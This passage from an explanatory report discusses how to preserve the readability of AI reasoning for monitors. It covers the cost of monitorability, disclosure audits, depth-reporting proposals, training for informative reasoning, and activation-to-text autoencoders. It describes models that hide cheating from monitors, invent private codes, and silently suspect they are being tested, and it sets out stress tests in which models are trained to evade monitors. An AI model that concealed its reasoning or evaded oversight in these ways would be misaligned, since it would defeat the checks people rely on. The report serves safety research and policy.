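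US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's Sam Altman about Astra in September. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. But no country seems to have a law requiring AI developers to keep reasoning readable, as the 1994 US wiretap law required telephone companies to keep calls accessible to police.

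### The monitorability tax

How much protection readable reasoning needs depends on what it costs. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, define the monitorability tax as the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability, and compare it with the benefit to society. In the terms used earlier, the tax is what a developer would gain by switching, after subtracting its own losses:

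T = PV(G) − C − V

A developer has a reason to switch only if T is positive, and outside protection is worth having only if T is also smaller than E, the benefit to everyone else.

Competition makes that case harder. Suppose two developers, A and B, could each switch to a design that reasons without words. Switching would save a developer 10, and a developer that switched alone would also take customers worth 20 from its rival. But each switch would cost both developers 10, because accidents with one developer's models would damage trust in the whole industry.

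| | B keeps readable reasoning | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps readable reasoning | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −30, B: +20 |
| A switches | A: +20, B: −30 | A: −10, B: −10 |

A is better off by 20 if it switches, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore switch and end up with −10, although both would prefer to stay at 0. Here the two companies share an interest in a voluntary agreement, provided each can check that the other is keeping it.

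If the design saved 30 instead of 10, both companies would gain 10 by switching together, and neither would want an agreement. If each switch also did 40 of harm to the public, only a government would have a reason to prevent switching. A national rule would work if both companies were under that government's authority. If B were abroad, A would lose 30 under the rule while B gained 40, so the government would also need an agreement with B's government. Pachocki, one company's chief scientist, has called for international coordination on AI, but his appeal doesn't bind any government.

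We don't know how much developers give up by avoiding latent reasoning, and we won't know at least until a latent design clearly beats the best ordinary models. OpenAI measured a related tradeoff in December 2025. It trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation to answer.

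OpenAI gives no single figure for the extra computation, but it is simple to calculate. The computation needed to write an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. For example, a model that uses 25 billion parameters and writes 12,000 tokens might match one that uses 100 billion and writes 2,000. The smaller model would then need 50 percent more computation.

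OpenAI trained each model only once, tested the models' abilities mostly on mathematics, science and coding, and did not account for the longer wait for an answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues present the full study in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

OpenAI also found a way to incur part of the tax only when necessary. A monitor can ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and read the reasoning the model writes before replying. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Seeing only the reply helped less, which suggests that models reveal more in their reasoning than in their replies.

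### Making a decline visible

An agreement between developers needs a way to detect breaches. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, which is the longest computation a model can do between readable points. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include internal prototypes, since an unreadable design is easier to stop at that stage.

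A company could disclose depth without revealing its designs to the public. It could express the figure as a multiple of some open model's depth, and an outside evaluator could check it by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. Depth alone would miss some kinds of hidden communication, so companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange internal numbers or store them as shared memories.

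Redwood Research also wants companies to stress-test their models. Testers would give a model a harmless main task and a harmful secret one, then check whether it could complete the secret task without a monitor noticing. They might start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then refine the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.

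The interval between reports affects whether a developer gains by cheating. Suppose the numbers in the two-developer example are yearly amounts and A looks two years ahead. If A secretly breaks the agreement, it gains 20 a year until B finds out and switches too, after which both lose 10 a year. If B finds out after six months, A gains 10 and then loses 15, so A loses overall by cheating. If B finds out after a year, A gains 20 and loses only 10. B would also need time to train a new model before switching, so real reports might have to come more often.

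Developers already publish some of what such checks would need. Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They started with 21 possible measures and chose five main indicators, one for each condition that monitoring depends on.

| Indicator | What it would show | Disclosure by each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details | Whether the model still needs to write out complex reasoning | Partial |
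| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions | Full |

All three companies got the same marks, but they are less comparable than this suggests because they define legibility and faithfulness differently and rely largely on private tests. "Partial" can mean that a company reported on a single subject or released summaries instead of raw data. Davies assigned the scores behind the choice of indicators for an earlier version of the work, and a co-author, Oliver Guest, reviewed them. About ten researchers then commented on the top-scoring indicators. Davies and Bearman call the precise rankings indicative.

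Davies and Bearman describe training pressure on the reasoning as the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but they give it the lowest possible mark for how well an outsider could verify it, and it is not among the five. A company could report a good legibility score while its training was teaching a model to leave out suspicious thoughts, as happened in Google's small experiment. Faithfulness tests might catch this later.

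Publicity may not change what companies do. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. They still think shared reporting would help, because each developer would be more willing to accept the tax if it could see its competitors doing the same.

### Limiting the design or testing the result

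A binding rule could restrict how developers build models, or it could set a test that finished models must pass. Under the second kind, an outcome rule, a company might be allowed to use a model internally only if the model failed to get sabotage past a monitor, even after testers had trained it to try.

An outcome rule would cover every cause of lost monitorability. OpenAI found that better pretraining helps models do more without written reasoning, and a limit on depth would not prevent that. An outcome rule would also let a developer comply by building a better monitor, so it would not block a useful new design if researchers learned to read internal numbers reliably.

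The case for an architecture rule is largely that a developer can calculate opaque serial depth before training, when the plan is still easy to change. An outcome test comes after the company has paid for the training run, when many employees want to release the model. They could dispute how hard the testers should have pushed the model, or offer a quick repair instead of retraining. Lock-in would then work against the safeguard, because the company is reluctant to give up a finished model it has invested in. Tests also cover only the misbehaviour their designers thought of, whereas engineers who read a chain of thought sometimes notice problems that nobody was looking for.

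An outcome test could also detect a change too late. Suppose the no-CoT time horizon of ordinary models doubles with each generation, while that of a new design triples. After one generation, the new design's horizon is 1.5 times as long. The likely range for Astra's horizon ran from 8 minutes to an hour, a factor of 7.5, and a 1.5-fold difference would be too small to detect with that much uncertainty. The difference would not exceed 7.5-fold until the fifth generation, and by then the company might have built all its training methods around the new design. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' no-CoT horizons change with perplexity, which would make an unusual rise easier to spot.

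Architecture rules also have a serious weakness, because a model well under the depth limit could still write reasoning that nobody understands. Choosing the limit is also difficult. If Irving is right that a limit in the hundreds of steps gives little protection, a politically acceptable limit might give almost none.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have proposed, in Davies and Bearman's summary, that voluntary commitments or regulation should preserve transparent architectures. Developers who want to depart from them would have to show that monitorability has not suffered. This combination seems better than either rule alone because doubtful evidence would count against the new design, although developers would still have to rely on imperfect tests.

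### Training models to write more informative reasoning

The monitorability tax would matter less if developers could reduce it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its own output. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares how likely each answer is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is on average after all of them:

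reward = (1 / length of answer) × [ln p(answer | own reasoning) − ln (average p(answer | each reasoning))]

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 in all four cases, the reward would be zero, because the answer's own reasoning would make it no more likely than the other attempts' reasoning did.

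A model could cheat by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase stands for a certain answer. To discourage this, the method penalises the model for changing what it outputs after a given piece of reasoning. The method also never shows the model a monitor's verdict, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for.

Anwar and colleagues shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and then tried to restore its readability with further training. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On graduate-level science questions, shortening lowered the average rating from 3.794 to 3.480. The further training recovered 56.3 percent of that loss while keeping 80.2 percent of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss and kept 72.5 percent of the savings.

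A harder test used a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating before the new training and 37.4 percent after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Training the model to write more brought detection to only 3.9 percent, so the improvement did not come from length. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5 percent of the cheating but also flagged 20.1 percent of honest solutions.

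This is a real improvement, but the monitor still missed more than six in ten cheats. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a shorter account of the work, report that the training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. The method cannot guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. It also does not change the architecture, so a model that can do half an hour's work without writing anything keeps that ability.

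### Translating internal numbers into text

Another approach is to read what the model did not write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic built from two copies of a language model. One copy receives a list of internal numbers from a middle or late layer and writes a description in English. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction:

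share explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the original numbers)

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as attractive because anyone can read a sentence, whereas earlier tools produced complex output that specialists had to interpret. Anthropic's versions scored 0.6 to 0.8 for reconstruction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. The reconstructions therefore missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

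Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

The tool also detected suspicions that the model did not voice. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports signs that Claude thought it was in a test on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. Nobody can check these readings directly, but one would expect such suspicions to be more common in tests than in real conversations.

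The descriptions are not always true. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more reliable if it is repeated across neighbouring tokens. They also replaced a rabbit with a mouse in a description and fed the change back into the model while it was planning a rhyme. This redirected the rhyme only about half the time.

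These errors matter more for a monitor than for an investigator, who can confirm a lead by other means. A monitor running on millions of conversations would have to act on many descriptions that nobody had checked. It would also need a lot of computation, because the copy that writes the descriptions is as large as the model it describes. If each description took 150 tokens, describing the numbers behind every token would take roughly 150 times as much computation as writing the text. Describing them for one token in a thousand would add only about 15 percent to the computation, but could miss a short hidden plan.

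Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find the tool especially well suited to audits, where it can suggest explanations for people to check. The Frontier Model Forum's condition for giving up architectures that need written reasoning was that methods of reading internal numbers give as much insight as that reasoning does. In January 2026, it judged that they did not yet do so. Anthropic published its tool four months later, and the errors in the tool's descriptions suggest that the condition is still unmet. Even so, draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are already discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.
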